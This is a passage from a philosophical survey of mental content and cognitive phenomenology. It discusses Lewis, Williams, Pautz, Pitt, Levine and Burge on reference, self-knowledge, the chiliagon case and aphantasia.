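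Grue loses to green in much the same way, because its definition mentions green, blue, a date and an observation. Quus₁, the function that gives 5 for numbers with more than ten billion digits, needs a clause that plus doesn't. The comparison between rabbits and their rivals is closer. A rabbit part isn't much harder to define than a rabbit, and a momentary rabbit stage may be easier to define from physics than an animal that lasts for years. But the test is how simple the whole interpretation is, and in the toy language, the manual for rabbit parts also had to translate "bik" as "is part of the same animal as" where its competitor had "is the same as". Such complications favour rabbits, though nobody has written out the definitions to check.

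Pautz points out that, for thoughts, Lewis instead derived the preference for natural contents from charity. A woman who has seen many green emeralds has better reason to believe that all emeralds are green than that all are grue, so it is more charitable to attribute the belief about green to her. Pautz thinks charity favours plus over quus in the same way, but that is less clear, at least for simple sums. "Two plus two equals four" and "two quus₁ two equals four" are both necessary truths, and counting two pairs of marbles supports them equally. If it is more reasonable to believe the first, that is presumably because plus is simpler.

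Naturalness doesn't guarantee that a term has a unique referent. The number i is a square root of −1, and so is −i. If we swapped them throughout the algebra of complex numbers, every truth would remain true, and neither root seems more natural than the other. Williams grants that naturalness may not settle cases like this, but suggests we could live with a little indeterminacy in abstruse mathematics. Few people would be troubled to learn that no fact settles which root "i" refers to.

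### Does reference have to respect naturalness?

In 2010, Horgan and Graham asked Lewis's followers what makes naturalness help determine what we think and mean. Even if green marks a real similarity among things and grue doesn't, it doesn't follow that a person's thought must be about green.

Pautz answers on Lewis's behalf that reference simply is a relation that involves naturalness, along with fit and other factors. He thinks identities don't need explaining, just as we don't need to explain why water is H₂O once we know that it is. We can still ask why the word "reference" picks out this relation rather than one that ignores naturalness. Lewis could appeal to his own theory here, since this relation is presumably the best candidate, on that theory, for what the word refers to.

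That shows the theory is consistent when applied to itself, but a false theory could also pass this test. Pitt makes a similar move when he identifies the content of a thought with an experience. If Lewis may stop at an identity, it is hard to see why Pitt may not. Lewis's theory does have one clear advantage, which is that it outlines how to get from facts about a person to the contents of her thoughts, whereas Pitt treats the link between an experience and its content as primitive. So Horgan and Graham's question is fair, but it also raises a problem for their own side.

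### Reading everything as arithmetic

Williams raises a problem that remains even if naturalness does help determine reference. He directs it at a version of Lewis's theory called global descriptivism, on which the correct interpretation of our language is the best one that makes our overall theory of the world true. Williams takes that theory to consist of everything we find too obvious to question. (Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds a tension between global descriptivism and Lewis's view that thought doesn't get its content from language.)

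The permuted interpretations were bound to be more complicated than the ordinary one, because we constructed them from it. Williams gets an independently constructed rival from a theorem that the logician Leon Henkin proved in 1949. According to the theorem, any consistent theory, at least in a fairly simple kind of language, has an interpretation on which all its sentences are true. We can use any things for the interpretation, as long as there are the right number of them.

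Take a theory with only two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". Introduce the name "Fido" for a dog and "Betsy" for something that isn't one. Then let "Fido" refer to the number 0 and "Betsy" to the number 1, and let "dog" apply to 0 and nothing else. Both sentences are true, though they are now about numbers.

Everything we find too obvious to question could be treated in the same way. Williams assumes that it doesn't commit us to infinitely many things, and asks anyone who disagrees to imagine a more cautious community. We could then give the arithmetical interpretation as a list of the numbers each word applies to. The list would be huge but finite, say m symbols long.

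The ordinary interpretation also takes a huge number of symbols to write out in fundamental terms, because we have to define rabbits and tables in terms of quarks. In a world that looks just like ours but where quarks consist of smaller particles, these definitions would be longer. With enough layers of ever smaller particles, the ordinary interpretation would take more than m symbols. The arithmetical list would stay the same length, because it doesn't mention particles. Williams calls such a world Pythagorean, and in it Lewis's test favours the arithmetical interpretation over the ordinary one.

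This is worse than the indeterminacy Putnam argued for, in which nothing makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits rather than to something else. In a Pythagorean world, "rabbit" would definitely not refer to rabbits, even though people there behave exactly as we do. Williams adds that we can't be sure our own world isn't Pythagorean, since nobody knows which of the two interpretations is shorter.

Williams traces the trouble to the assumption that only fundamental physics supplies perfectly natural properties. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams (2011) considers three ways to repair the theory. The simplest is to allow that some large-scale properties, perhaps including being a rabbit, are highly natural in their own right, so we no longer have to define them in terms of particles. This would block the argument, but would also give up Lewis's picture of a world whose basic features are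 all microscopic.

Pautz thinks Lewis could have answered without changing his view of naturalness, as Brian Weatherson independently suggested. Charity requires Karl's beliefs to be reasonable on his evidence. When Karl sees a tomato, his experience gives him a reason to believe that something red and round is there, but no reason to believe that 0 has a certain arithmetical property. So an interpretation on which all his beliefs are about numbers makes him wildly unreasonable. This is a good reply, but it defends the version of Lewis's theory that starts with Karl's beliefs and abandons the one Williams attacked, which starts with sentences. It also assumes that Karl's evidence is about tomatoes.

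### What fixes the evidence?

Lewis counted Karl's history of evidence among the physical facts about him. Pautz objects that this evidence depends on Karl's experiences, which in Pautz's view consist in representing the world in a certain way, for example as containing something red and round. An account of Karl's evidence must therefore explain what gives his experiences their content, which is the kind of question Lewis set out to answer. Charity can't answer it, because we apply charity by using Karl's evidence to work out his beliefs, and it would be circular to then use his beliefs to work out his evidence.

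Lewis briefly suggested that if round things in front of people typically cause a certain state in them, we can plausibly interpret that state as an experience of something round. But light and retinal images cause that state too, so the stopping problem returns. Also, many brain states that track Karl's surroundings aren't experiences.

In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams gives the more detailed answer that Lewis's theory needed. He builds his account in layers, starting with perception, whose content he explains by biological function, much as Neander did for the toad. If Karl's visual system is in a state whose function is to respond to red, round things, Karl has evidence that something red and round is there. The correct interpretation of his beliefs and desires is then the one that makes him most rational, given that evidence and what he is disposed to do. Besides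 the physical facts he starts from, Williams relies on facts about what it is rational to believe and do.

Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, argues that functions don't fix a person's evidence definitely enough. He imagines a planet where every black object has a red core that nobody can reach and every white object has a green one. A fast chemical process links the colour of the core to the colour of the surface. When an inhabitant looks at a black object, his visual state tracks both the surface and the core. Pautz sees nothing in the physical facts that could make the state represent one rather than the other. He thinks we could stipulate that only tracking the surface counts, but then two almost identical relations would differ completely in what they gave the man reason to believe.

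In another of Pautz's cases, Harry comes from a planet with a blue sky and Sally from one with a yellow sky. The same type of brain state evolved to track blue in Harry's species and yellow in Sally's. They have a baby who is born without eyes but with a complete visual cortex. One day the baby goes into this state and hallucinates a colour. The state has the function of tracking blue on his father's side and yellow on his mother's. If function determines what an experience is like, there is no fact about whether the baby's experience is bluish or yellowish. Pautz regards this as incoherent, because he thinks an experience must have some definite character.

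The baby is less of a problem for Williams than for someone who thinks that what an experience is like depends on its function. Williams doesn't explicitly say that it does, as Pautz acknowledges. He could say that the baby's experience has a definite colour but that it is indeterminate what the experience gives the baby evidence for, which isn't so strange when the baby has never seen anything. The planet with the hidden cores is a harder case, because its inhabitants have normal eyesight and an ordinary history of selection. If the core is what mattered for their survival, Neander would presumably say that their eyes have the function of responding to the core by responding to the surface. If neither the core nor the surface mattered more, the theory probably does leave the content indeterminate.

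### Experience as the anchor

Pautz keeps Lewis's principles but changes the starting point. On the theory he called phenomenal functionalism in 2013, Karl's sensory experiences have determinate content that doesn't reduce to causes, functions or any other physical relation. These experiences give Karl his evidence, and the best interpretation then settles everything else he believes and desires.

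Pautz (2021) develops this in more detail. He thinks experience itself represents only simple things such as colours, shapes and movements. Suppose Karl, who doesn't yet have a language, sees a rock flying towards his head and moves aside. His behaviour alone would fit the interpretation that he believes the rock is moving away, wants it to hit him, and thinks stepping aside will magically bring it back. But he can see the rock coming. On the best interpretation, he believes what his experience supports, that the rock is coming towards him, and has an ordinary desire not to be hurt.

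The theory also predicts where content will be indeterminate. Karl can see that there are three shells on the ground, so he can believe that there are three. Now suppose that a hidden mechanism in his brain makes him wave his arms whenever he faces a pile of exactly 167 shells. We could interpret him as correctly believing that there are 167 and wanting to wave at piles of 167, or as mistakenly believing that there are 168 and wanting to wave at piles of 168. The two sizes of pile look the same to him, so his experience doesn't favour either interpretation, and he has no determinate belief about the exact number.

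Karl can have such beliefs once he has language. Words for small numbers and visible things get their meaning from beliefs he could already have. He and his neighbours then continue the series of number words, intending each new word to stand for the next number. They also introduce a sign for addition. They have used it only finitely many times, but Pautz says the simplest or most natural rule that fits their use is the rule for plus.

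So naturalness, not experience, excludes quus₁. Experience helps to make Karl's words refer to numbers at all, but nothing in his experience is more like addition than like quus₁. Pautz's theory therefore still needs an answer to Horgan and Graham's question about naturalness, at least for arithmetic. Someone who accepts Lewis's answer may also wonder whether a machine with no experience could mean plus in the same way if it used the sign as Karl does.

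### A creature with no experience

Pautz thinks such a machine could not. He describes Robot Karl, who functions much as Karl does but has never had an experience. Robot Karl has no sensory evidence, so charity can't exclude the strange interpretations of his behaviour. Many accounts of what he believed and wanted would be equally good. In general, Pautz claims that a creature that never had the capacity for experience, and doesn't belong to a community with that capacity, has no determinate beliefs or desires. He is inclined to say it has no beliefs or desires at all, but admits this may be partly a question of how to use the words.

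This gives consciousness the role that Graham, Horgan and Tienson wanted for it, without relying on any feeling of thinking. It also explains how experience helps determine the content of thoughts, whereas Strawson said only that it can.

Pautz has to accept an irreducible relation between Karl and the colours and shapes he is conscious of, which brings danglers of its own. He hopes that experiences vary with brain states systematically enough that a handful of danglers will do. He also leaves facts about reasons unreduced, as Williams does, and in 2013 he admitted that he couldn't say exactly what makes one interpretation the best.

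Pautz's result about Robot Karl has its own drawback. Suppose the robot spent every morning stalking rabbits, ignored everything else in the field and changed its route whenever a rabbit moved. We would naturally say that it was looking for rabbits, and we could use that description to predict what it would do next. On Pautz's theory, the description would be a convenient way of speaking, and no fact would make it more accurate than countless other accounts of the robot's aims.

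In support, Pautz argues that even an ideal interpreter who knew all the physical facts about such a creature couldn't deduce what it believed. Like the case of the Martian who can't tell rabbits from rabbit parts, this is only some evidence, as Pautz accepts. But he thinks past failures give strong reason to doubt that anyone can even sketch how physical facts would settle the creature's beliefs.

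Williams's 2020 book contains a sketch of this kind, if we grant him facts about what is rational. On his account, a robot whose sensors had acquired the function of detecting red, round things would have evidence about such things, and charity would apply to it as it does to Karl. Pautz's conclusion therefore depends on whether a state that nobody experiences can be evidence. His best argument that it can't is the planet with the hidden cores, where function doesn't seem to settle what the evidence is about. But tomatoes on Earth don't have hidden cores whose colour is linked to that of their skins, so Pautz needs a further argument to show that function would also fail to settle what a tomato-picking robot's evidence is about.

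## Knowing at once what one is thinking

A woman on a bus thinks that the shop is shut. If somebody asks what is on her mind, she can answer straight away, without working it out from her words and behaviour as a friend would have to. Quine and Kripke began with doubts about whether anything settles what we think. Pitt (2004), in *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, begins with this ordinary knowledge of one's own thoughts and argues that nobody could have it unless thoughts had a phenomenal character of their own.

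### Three abilities

Pitt calls such knowledge "Immediate", meaning that it is conscious, comes from introspection and doesn't rest on inference. He thinks it involves three abilities, each of which requires something different of experience.

| What the woman can do | Example | What Pitt thinks this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her thought from other kinds of conscious state | It isn't an itch or a tune in her head | A character that only thoughts have ("proprietary") |
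| Tell it from her other thoughts | It isn't the thought that the bank is shut | A different character for each thought ("distinctive") |
| Identify it | It is the thought that the shop is shut | A character that makes it the thought it is ("individuative") |

The argument's premises are that we can identify our conscious thoughts Immediately, and that we couldn't do so unless each type of thought had a character with all three features. It follows that each type has one.

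To explain the third feature, Pitt borrows from Fred Dretske's account of seeing. To see an apple, a person only has to tell it from its surroundings by how it looks, even if she has no idea what it is. To see that it is rotten, she must also believe that it is, perhaps because it looks brown in conditions where it wouldn't unless it were rotten. The property she notices, brownness, then differs from the one she learns about, rottenness. Pitt argues that this can't happen in introspection, because a conscious state has no appearance apart from itself. For example, nobody could discover that a sensation was a pain from the fact that it felt pleasant. So if the woman knows which thought she is having just by attending to it, the character she attends to must be what makes it that thought.

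This leads to the phenomenal determination thesis. If a certain character makes a thought the thought that the shop is shut, then anyone who has an experience with that character thinks that the shop is shut. The argument doesn't use the examples of rabbit parts or quus, and it doesn't depend on every physical account of content failing. It also has an advantage over examples like the one about boring relatives, because people don't have to notice a special feeling. Even someone who finds no such feeling may have to accept the argument if nothing else explains what she can do.

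The first premise is hard to deny, at least in its everyday sense. If the woman could identify a thought only by inferring what it was from other thoughts, she would have to identify those by inference too, and could never begin. The premise allows for error, since she could be distracted and misreport her thought. The second premise is more vulnerable, since any other explanation of how she knows what she is thinking would refute it.

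### A second thought that is usually right

Joseph Levine replied in 2011 that a reliable mechanism would be enough to explain how we know at once what we are thinking. He assumes that thinking is having sentences of an inner code, "mentalese", in one's head. When the sentence for "the shop is shut" occurs, a mechanism produces another, for "I am thinking that the shop is shut". If the mechanism is reliable, the second thought counts as knowledge. The woman hasn't inferred it, and the account doesn't require thinking to feel like anything. Levine calls this explicit self-knowledge. He also recognises an implicit kind, which is just thinking the first thought with understanding.

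Pitt had already considered a mechanism of this sort and objected that it could give the woman a true belief about her thought without making her aware of the thought itself. If a dog in plain view caused a man to believe that a dog was there, but how it looked played no part in causing the belief, he wouldn't have seen that it was a dog.

Pitt (2011), in *Introspection, Phenomenality and the Availability of Intentional Content*, adds that we often examine our thoughts at will. A person can browse through what is in her mind, notice a tune, a ringing in her ears and a thought, and choose to judge which thought it is. He says an automatic mechanism can't explain this. But a person can choose to start a process without observing how it works. For example, she can decide to recall a telephone number, and the number comes to her.

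Pitt's more ambitious objection is that this account leads to a regress. Suppose the mechanism leaves its message, "I am thinking that the shop is shut", on a board in the woman's mind. The message is useless unless she knows what it means. If she could know that only through a third thought, she would need a fourth to know what the third meant, and so on. Pitt argues that, to stop the regress, some thought must make its content plain just by occurring consciously, and that only phenomenal character could do that.

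Levine's side can reject the first step. A driver who sees a red light knows that the light is red without first identifying her belief as a belief about the light. In the same way, the woman may know what she is thinking simply by having the second thought. She would need a third thought only to know about the second. Pitt would answer that her knowledge is conscious, so the content of the second thought must be apparent to her. He and Levine disagree about whether it must be apparent by having a phenomenal character. In a later chapter, *Cognitive Phenomenology*, Levine repeats his complaint that Pitt's argument works only if we build such phenomenology into our conception of the knowledge from the start.

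Pitt replies that he doesn't beg the question by pointing to an ability we plainly have and finding that only one thing explains it. This is a fair defence of the claim that a thinker knows what she is thinking without inference. It is less convincing if the ability already includes having the content appear in consciousness, since his opponents don't grant that it appears there.

Pitt's argument about how we tell thoughts apart is stronger. Levine suggested that we do it by features of the mentalese sentences, which accompany the contents but aren't the contents. A cloakroom attendant can tell ticket 12 from ticket 13 and return the right coat every time without knowing what either coat looks like. Features like these might give the woman the first two abilities, but the third would need a further explanation. Inner speech has the same limitation. Pitt points out that he and a Frenchman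 can silently say different words and both think that Paris is beautiful but boring.

Another explanation is that the woman looks at the world instead of her mind. Gareth Evans observed that a person asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, not her own state. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Following the rule produces a true belief, because anyone who recognises that the shop is shut believes that it is shut. But Byrne's *Knowing that I am Thinking* concerns thinking in a sense that includes musing and daydreaming, and Pitt argues in his 2024 book that a rule of this form won't work for thinking in that sense. The woman can entertain the idea that the shop is shut without believing it, and nothing about the shop shows whether she is entertaining it.

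### Thoughts that contain what they report

Tyler Burge gave a simpler explanation in 1988. To think "I am thinking that the shop is shut", the woman has to think that the shop is shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares this to writing, since nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without also writing "water is wet". The judgement therefore makes itself true, and the woman can't attach it to the wrong thought, because the thought it reports is part of it.

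Burge wanted to show that we can know our thoughts even if their content depends on our surroundings. When someone judges that she is thinking a certain thought, her judgement contains that thought, and whatever gives the thought its content gives the judgement the same content. So she doesn't have to investigate her surroundings first. Pitt cites this idea to defend his first premise against people who think this dependence would rule out immediate knowledge. But the idea also threatens his second premise, because it explains why the thinker is right by the structure of her judgement, without mentioning what it is like to make it.

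However, a judgement that is bound to be right isn't obviously knowledge. A blindfolded man who says "I am here" is right wherever he is, but he may have no idea where that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar doubt about Burge's judgements. Boghossian also objected that Burge's account doesn't cover the judgement "I was just now thinking that the shop is shut", because that judgement doesn't make itself true.

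The account fits best when the woman thinks the thought in ascribing it to herself. If the thought came to her unbidden and she noticed it a second later, we still need to explain why she repeated that thought rather than another. Perhaps a mechanism like Levine's passes the thought on, and Burge's point then explains why she can't be wrong when she says what she is thinking now. Together the two accounts seem to explain most of what Pitt describes, though he would say they leave out her awareness of the thought.

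### Acquaintance without a feeling

Pautz argues that even direct awareness of a thought wouldn't require the thought to have a phenomenal character. Bertrand Russell, who popularized the term "acquaintance" among philosophers for such awareness, allowed that we could be acquainted with the fact that two plus two equals four, which isn't a phenomenal state. The woman might be acquainted with her thought in a similar way.

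Pautz also returns to his imagined people who match us physically and in sensory experience but lack cognitive phenomenology. One of them sees a tomato, says to himself "that's a round tomato" and shows in the usual ways that he understands the sentence. Then, without any conscious inference, he assents to "I believe that's a round tomato". Pautz sees no reason to deny that this person knows what he believes. His belief about himself is true, it isn't true by accident, and it fits what he sees and the words he hears in his head. This makes him a harder case for Pitt than a creature with only a reliable mechanism.

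Pitt has to say that this man lacks the kind of knowledge we have. In the 2024 book, he compares a conscious state without phenomenal properties to a physical object without a shape, but he admits that he has no argument for this intuition. In 2011 he tried to shift the burden of proof. Phenomenal character makes a taste different from a sound, and a sweet taste different from a salty one. If every other kind of conscious state works like this, he says, anyone who treats thoughts as an exception should explain why.

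Levine's explanation draws on a theory of consciousness he finds attractive, on which being conscious of something is like having it depicted. Depictions consist of colours, shapes, sounds and the like, and no picture could show that 2 − 2a is greater than 0 whenever a is less than 1. When Levine worked out why this is true, he noticed only images of symbols and a few fractions he was trying out. He concludes that he was acquainted with representations of the fact, not with the fact itself. Other philosophers report the opposite, and how rich the experience of thinking is remains a separate question.

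By 2024 Pitt had come to think that his argument established more than he had realised. In the earlier paper, he held that the phenomenal character of a thought expresses a proposition, which is an abstract object outside the mind. He now argues that the character must be the content, because we know the content itself by introspection, and we couldn't know an abstract object outside the mind, or our relation to it, in that way. On this view, a proposition, insofar as we can think it, is a type of experience. Two people who think that the shop is shut have separate instances of one type, as two people can have the same kind of headache.

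Pitt also distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Someone who eats sea urchin without being told what it is knows what it tastes like just by tasting it. Pitt calls this acquaintance-knowledge. If she then learns what she ate, she can also know that sea urchin tastes like this, which requires concepts and a belief. Likewise, the woman acquaintance-knows her thought by having it consciously, and on that basis she can form the belief that she is thinking that the shop is shut. She doesn't need a third thought to know this second one, because she acquaintance-knows it too by having it consciously.

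Another of Pitt's examples shows how little acquaintance-knowledge includes. Suppose Mary, the colour scientist, leaves her black-and-white room for a hall full of coloured patches but no familiar objects. She sees red and knows what it looks like, but she doesn't know that it is red. If thoughts were like that, someone could think that the shop is shut and still have to find out which thought it was. Nobody seems to be in that position. Burge can explain this by saying that we identify a thought by thinking it again as part of our judgement, rather than by matching an experience with a label. Pitt can say that the experience already is the content, which makes identifying a thought rather unlike recognising a colour or a taste.

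### "I am thinking about rabbits"

Suppose someone sees a rabbit, thinks "there's a rabbit" and then thinks "I am thinking about rabbits". Suppose also that Quine is right, and no fact makes her concept of a rabbit refer to rabbits rather than to rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. Her second thought uses the same concept as her first, so we have to interpret that concept the same way in both.

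| Her concept refers to | Her first thought is about | Her second thought ascribes to her | Is the second thought true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbits | rabbits | a thought about rabbits | yes |
| rabbit stages | rabbit stages | a thought about rabbit stages | yes |
| undetached rabbit parts | undetached rabbit parts | a thought about undetached rabbit parts | yes |

The second thought would be false only if we interpreted the two thoughts differently, taking the first to be about rabbit stages and the second to ascribe a thought about whole rabbits. On Burge's account we can't do that, because the judgement contains the thought it reports. On Levine's, the mechanism copies a mentalese symbol from one thought into the other, and the copy stands for whatever the original stands for. Either way, "I am thinking about rabbits" is true on every interpretation, so its truth doesn't favour any of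 them. The second thought inherits the indeterminacy of the first, just as a photocopy of a doodle that could equally be Anna or her twin is no more a picture of Anna than the original.

Even so, she still has her ordinary self-knowledge. She can tell her thought from an itch and from a thought about owls, and she can say without inference which thought it is, using the words she would use to express it.

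If she protests that she is thinking about rabbits and not about rabbit stages, her protest doesn't single out one interpretation any more than her first report did. Quine's doubt also applies to her concept of a stage. If we reinterpret all her concepts together, including the concept of thinking about something, her protest stays true, as every true sentence did in the permutation argument.

*Deference and Self-Knowledge* discusses a related case, in which Smith unknowingly moves to a planet where a different liquid, "twater", takes the place of water. On Burge's view, after some years there his "water" thoughts are about twater. His judgements about what he is currently thinking are true both before and after the change. But if someone tells him that he has moved back and forth, without giving the dates, he can't say which liquid he was thinking about last year. The dates would settle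 that question, so this is underdetermination, whereas on Quine's view no further information would settle the question about the rabbit. In both cases, a person can be right about her current thought without being able to distinguish its content from a rival content.

Pitt's first premise can therefore mean two things. It may mean only that the woman can identify her thought in the everyday way, which is obviously true but compatible with indeterminacy. Or it may mean that she knows she is thinking about rabbits as opposed to rabbit stages. She can't know that unless it is a fact, and Quine denies that there is such a fact. Only the stronger reading could support the determination thesis, which requires a single content for each character, and then only if the rival explanations fail. But that reading assumes the determinacy that Quine denies, so although Pitt's argument doesn't start from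 Quine, it can't be used to answer him.

Pitt could answer that knowing a thought by acquaintance doesn't involve a second thought that could inherit the first one's indeterminacy. A pain doesn't need an interpretation to be a pain. If a thought's content is its phenomenal character, that content doesn't need one either, so the first thought isn't indeterminate. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that content is phenomenal character, which the argument was meant to prove. Without that assumption, a thinker could be acquainted with an experience whose character was definite, like that of Kripke's headache, while nothing settled whether the experience was about rabbits or rabbit stages.

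*Levine on the Phenomenology of Thought*, a blog report of one of his talks, reports his suggestion that someone convinced by Quine might discover that she had been radically wrong about what she thought. Levine took this to count against the view that what a thought is about constitutes how it appears to the thinker. But if self-ascriptions are as indeterminate as the thoughts they describe, "I am thinking about rabbits" could still be true if Quine were right. She would have been wrong only if she also believed that her thought was about rabbits and not about any rival candidate, such as rabbit stages. Many people know when they are thinking about rabbits without ever having considered rabbit stages.

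## Chiliagon or megagon: is phenomenal character fine enough?

Pitt holds that thoughts with different contents always differ in what they are like. Shapes that nobody can tell apart by eye are a hard test of this claim. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million. In a regular chiliagon twenty centimetres across, each side is about 0.6 millimetres long and stays within half a thousandth of a millimetre of the circle through the corners. A megagon comes even closer, so both look like circles, and anyone who tries to picture one will picture a circle. Descartes wrote in his *Meditations* (1641) that he understood what a chiliagon was as well as he understood what a triangle was, but that his mental picture of it was no different from his picture of a figure with ten thousand sides.

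In 2010, Mendelovici used these shapes to construct two thoughts with the same imagery and words. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a woman who mistakenly uses the word "megagon" for chiliagons looks at a chiliagon and thinks, "That's a megagon." A man who uses the word correctly looks at a megagon and thinks the same words. Both see what looks like a circle and hear the same sentence in their heads, but she is thinking of a figure with a thousand sides and he is thinking of one with a million. If what it is like to have the two thoughts differs, sensory phenomenology can't explain the difference, and the obvious explanation is that their contents differ.

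The determination thesis implies that a thought about a chiliagon differs in phenomenal character from a thought about a megagon, because it holds that thoughts with different contents must have different characters. Horgan and Tienson's stronger view adds that thoughts with the same content must have the same character.

| Characters of two thoughts | Their contents | Does the determination thesis allow this? | Do Horgan and Tienson allow it? |
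|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | yes | yes |
| different | different | yes | yes |
| different | same | yes | no |
| same | different | no | no |

Nobody can check Mendelovici's example by introspection, because the thoughts belong to different people. If someone corrected the woman, she could try to compare her old thoughts with her new ones. But she would have to rely on memory, and she would probably say "a thousand" or "a million" to herself, which would add a sensory difference between the thoughts. We also don't need a difference in feeling to explain how the contents differ. If someone asked how many sides the figure had, she would answer "a thousand" and he would answer "a million", even if neither had the number in mind beforehand. So the example illustrates what the thesis predicts but doesn't show that the prediction is true. The prediction is demanding, since thoughts about a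 figure with a thousand sides would also have to feel different from thoughts about one with a thousand and one.

### Hearing a sentence in two ways

Defenders of cognitive phenomenology usually start from contrasts that are easier to notice. The philosopher Charles Siewert asks readers to compare reading a difficult passage while their attention wanders with reading it and understanding it. Strawson compares a French speaker with an English speaker who knows no French as both listen to the news in French. But a single feeling of understanding, the same for every sentence, could explain both contrasts. Kriegel therefore imagines two languages whose words look and sound alike, but in which the same report describes a faraway war in one and tells a bedtime story in the other. A speaker of either language would understand the report, but the two would presumably have very different experiences.

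A single listener can make this kind of comparison with an ambiguous sentence, like the one about boring relatives. One of Siewert's examples begins "Before she had a chance to pass the bar", which can be about an abandoned legal career or a trip around town. Opponents reply that a war and a bedtime story bring to mind different pictures and emotions, and so do a courtroom and a pub. Elijah Chudnoff tried to avoid this reply with an array of dots, which people can look at by itself or as part of a mathematical proof. The dots look the same both times, but an opponent can attribute any difference in experience to the words of the proof. So people report a difference most confidently in examples where the imagery or the words probably differ too. The contents in those examples also differ much more than "thousand-sided" and "million-sided" do.

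Siewert also appeals to sudden realisations. A friend asks, "Did you bring the book?" For a moment he has no idea which book she means, and then he knows. He says this can happen without words or any mental image of the book. Alvin Goldman makes a related point about having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The speaker lacks the sound of the word but is aware of what she wants to say. Eric Lormand replies that she experiences something like silence, together with a feeling of effort, and that both are sensory. Silence and effort wouldn't explain how she can reject wrong words, so something in her must distinguish the meaning she wants from others. But that could be a disposition to recognise the right word, which need not be part of what her experience is like.

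### One thought, many experiences

Wilson's two thoughts about the President, only one of which came with sounds and pictures, seem to have the same content but different phenomenal character. Horgan and Tienson could reply that the cognitive phenomenology was the same both times and only the sounds and pictures changed. Wilson would presumably deny that there was any cognitive phenomenology the second time.

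Bayne and McClelland's example of a blue wall is another apparent case, since seeing the wall and judging that it is there seem to have the same content but no shared character. Preston Lennon, in *In Defense of Cognitive Phenomenology*, replies that this problem also arises between the senses, so it isn't peculiar to thought. A coin can look round and feel round without the two experiences having any obvious felt element in common.

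Bailey and Richards argue that mental pictures and the content of thoughts can vary independently. Of three people who believe that dinner will be meatloaf, one may picture a plate of food, another a grandmother famous for the dish, and a third the rock singer Meat Loaf. And two people might picture the same plate while one thinks that dinner will be meatloaf and the other thinks that soy loaf is a healthy snack. This is a good objection to the view that mental pictures determine content. Horgan and Tienson can answer that the cognitive phenomenology differs even when the pictures are the same.

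Bailey and Richards also object more generally that Horgan and Tienson show, at most, that thoughts with a certain character always have a certain content. To show that a thought has its content because of its character, Horgan and Tienson would also have to show that the content never occurs without that character. Otherwise even a creature with no experiences might have thoughts with the same content. But if content and character always vary together, it is unclear why character should explain content. Many philosophers hold the opposite, that an experience has its character because of what it represents.

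The demand that phenomenal character and content always vary together seems too strong. A scarlet scarf is red because it is scarlet, even though a crimson scarf is red too. Similarly, several different characters might each ground the same content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia allows. Laasik (2019), in *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content*, draws on Edmund Husserl to defend the priority of character in perception. He explains a perception's content in terms of what it would take to bring the object more fully into view, and he traces this to the basic character of visual and other sensations. His account is promising for seeing a polygon, since the viewer could see its sides better by moving closer, but it is hard to extend to the thought that the polygon has exactly a thousand sides.

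Polygons also raise a problem about infinity, because there is a different thought for every possible number of sides. Bailey and Richards point out that a finite mind can't have a separate, simple feeling for each of infinitely many thoughts. Thoughts would have to get their phenomenal characters by combining a limited stock of parts, as sentences combine words. Mental pictures don't seem to work like this. A picture of a rabbit hopping over a fence isn't just a picture of a rabbit added to a picture of a fence, because the rabbit in the separate picture might be asleep. Bailey and Richards also compare the thought that undetached rabbit parts have tail subsets with the thought that there are subsets, rabbit tails and undetached rabbit parts. The same images could accompany both, but only the first is about how these things are related.

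Non-sensory feelings might combine better, but Bailey and Richards suspect that they could do so only if their structure came from the contents. Pitt could accept that the structures match, since he holds that contents are identical to phenomenal characters. A thinker with a feeling for each of the ten digits and some way of ordering them could have a different experience for every number of sides. But such an experience is hard to tell apart from hearing or picturing the numeral, which would be sensory.

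### Thoughts without words or images

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies inner experience by having participants carry a beeper that goes off at random times. When it does, they immediately write down what they were experiencing, and a researcher interviews them about it within 24 hours. In 2008, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used this method with thirty college students, taking ten moments from each. As Lennon reports in *In Defense of Recombination* (2025), 22% of the experiences involved what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. It was about as common as inner speech, mental pictures, feelings and sensory awareness.

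Hurlburt and Akhter (2008) define unsymbolized thinking as the experience of an explicit, differentiated thought that doesn't include words, images or any other symbols. They draw on thousands of examples from hundreds of people over thirty years. Some descriptions are surprisingly precise. For one thought, they considered "it sounds like an old lady" more accurate than "I sound like an old lady".

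This is better evidence than a philosopher's report about a favourite example, because the beeper chooses the moment and the participants have no theory to defend. If people can distinguish "it" from "I" in a thought without words, then thinking may involve finer differences than images can explain. But the reports show only what the participants took themselves to be thinking, not how they knew. Levine's mechanism, which produces a second thought about the first, could let someone report a thought precisely even if it had no feeling of its own. Some of the precision may also have come from the notes and the interview, where participants had to put their thoughts into words. And a random sample is unlikely to include two thoughts that match in every sensory respect and differ only in content.

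### People without mental pictures

Jesse Prinz and other opponents of cognitive phenomenology hold that a thought is conscious only if some image or inner speech accompanies it and can account for what the thought is like. Lennon tests this claim on people with aphantasia. In *Aphantasia and hyperphantasia*, Zeman (2025) describes their conscious, waking imagery as markedly reduced or absent, and reports growing evidence that the condition has its own behavioural, physiological and neural correlates.

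Lennon, in *What can aphantasia tell us about conscious thought?*, argues that people with aphantasia have some thoughts that are conscious but aren't accompanied by anything sensory that could account for the experience. If he is right on both points, some conscious thinking isn't sensory. He supports the second point mainly with studies by Zeman and colleagues. People with aphantasia gave much lower ratings than a control group when asked how vividly they could picture such things as a rising sun or a shopfront. Most said that they counted the windows in their homes by "knowledge" or "memory" rather than by picturing them. When one man without imagery tried to imagine things in a brain scanner, he used largely frontal networks, whereas a control group used visual networks at the back of the brain.

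For the second point, Lennon quotes online forum posts in which people describe their thinking. "I just think," one wrote. "There aren't words or images that go with it." Another said, "I FEEL my thought, in a more abstract way." Lennon thinks we should believe such reports unless we find evidence against them.

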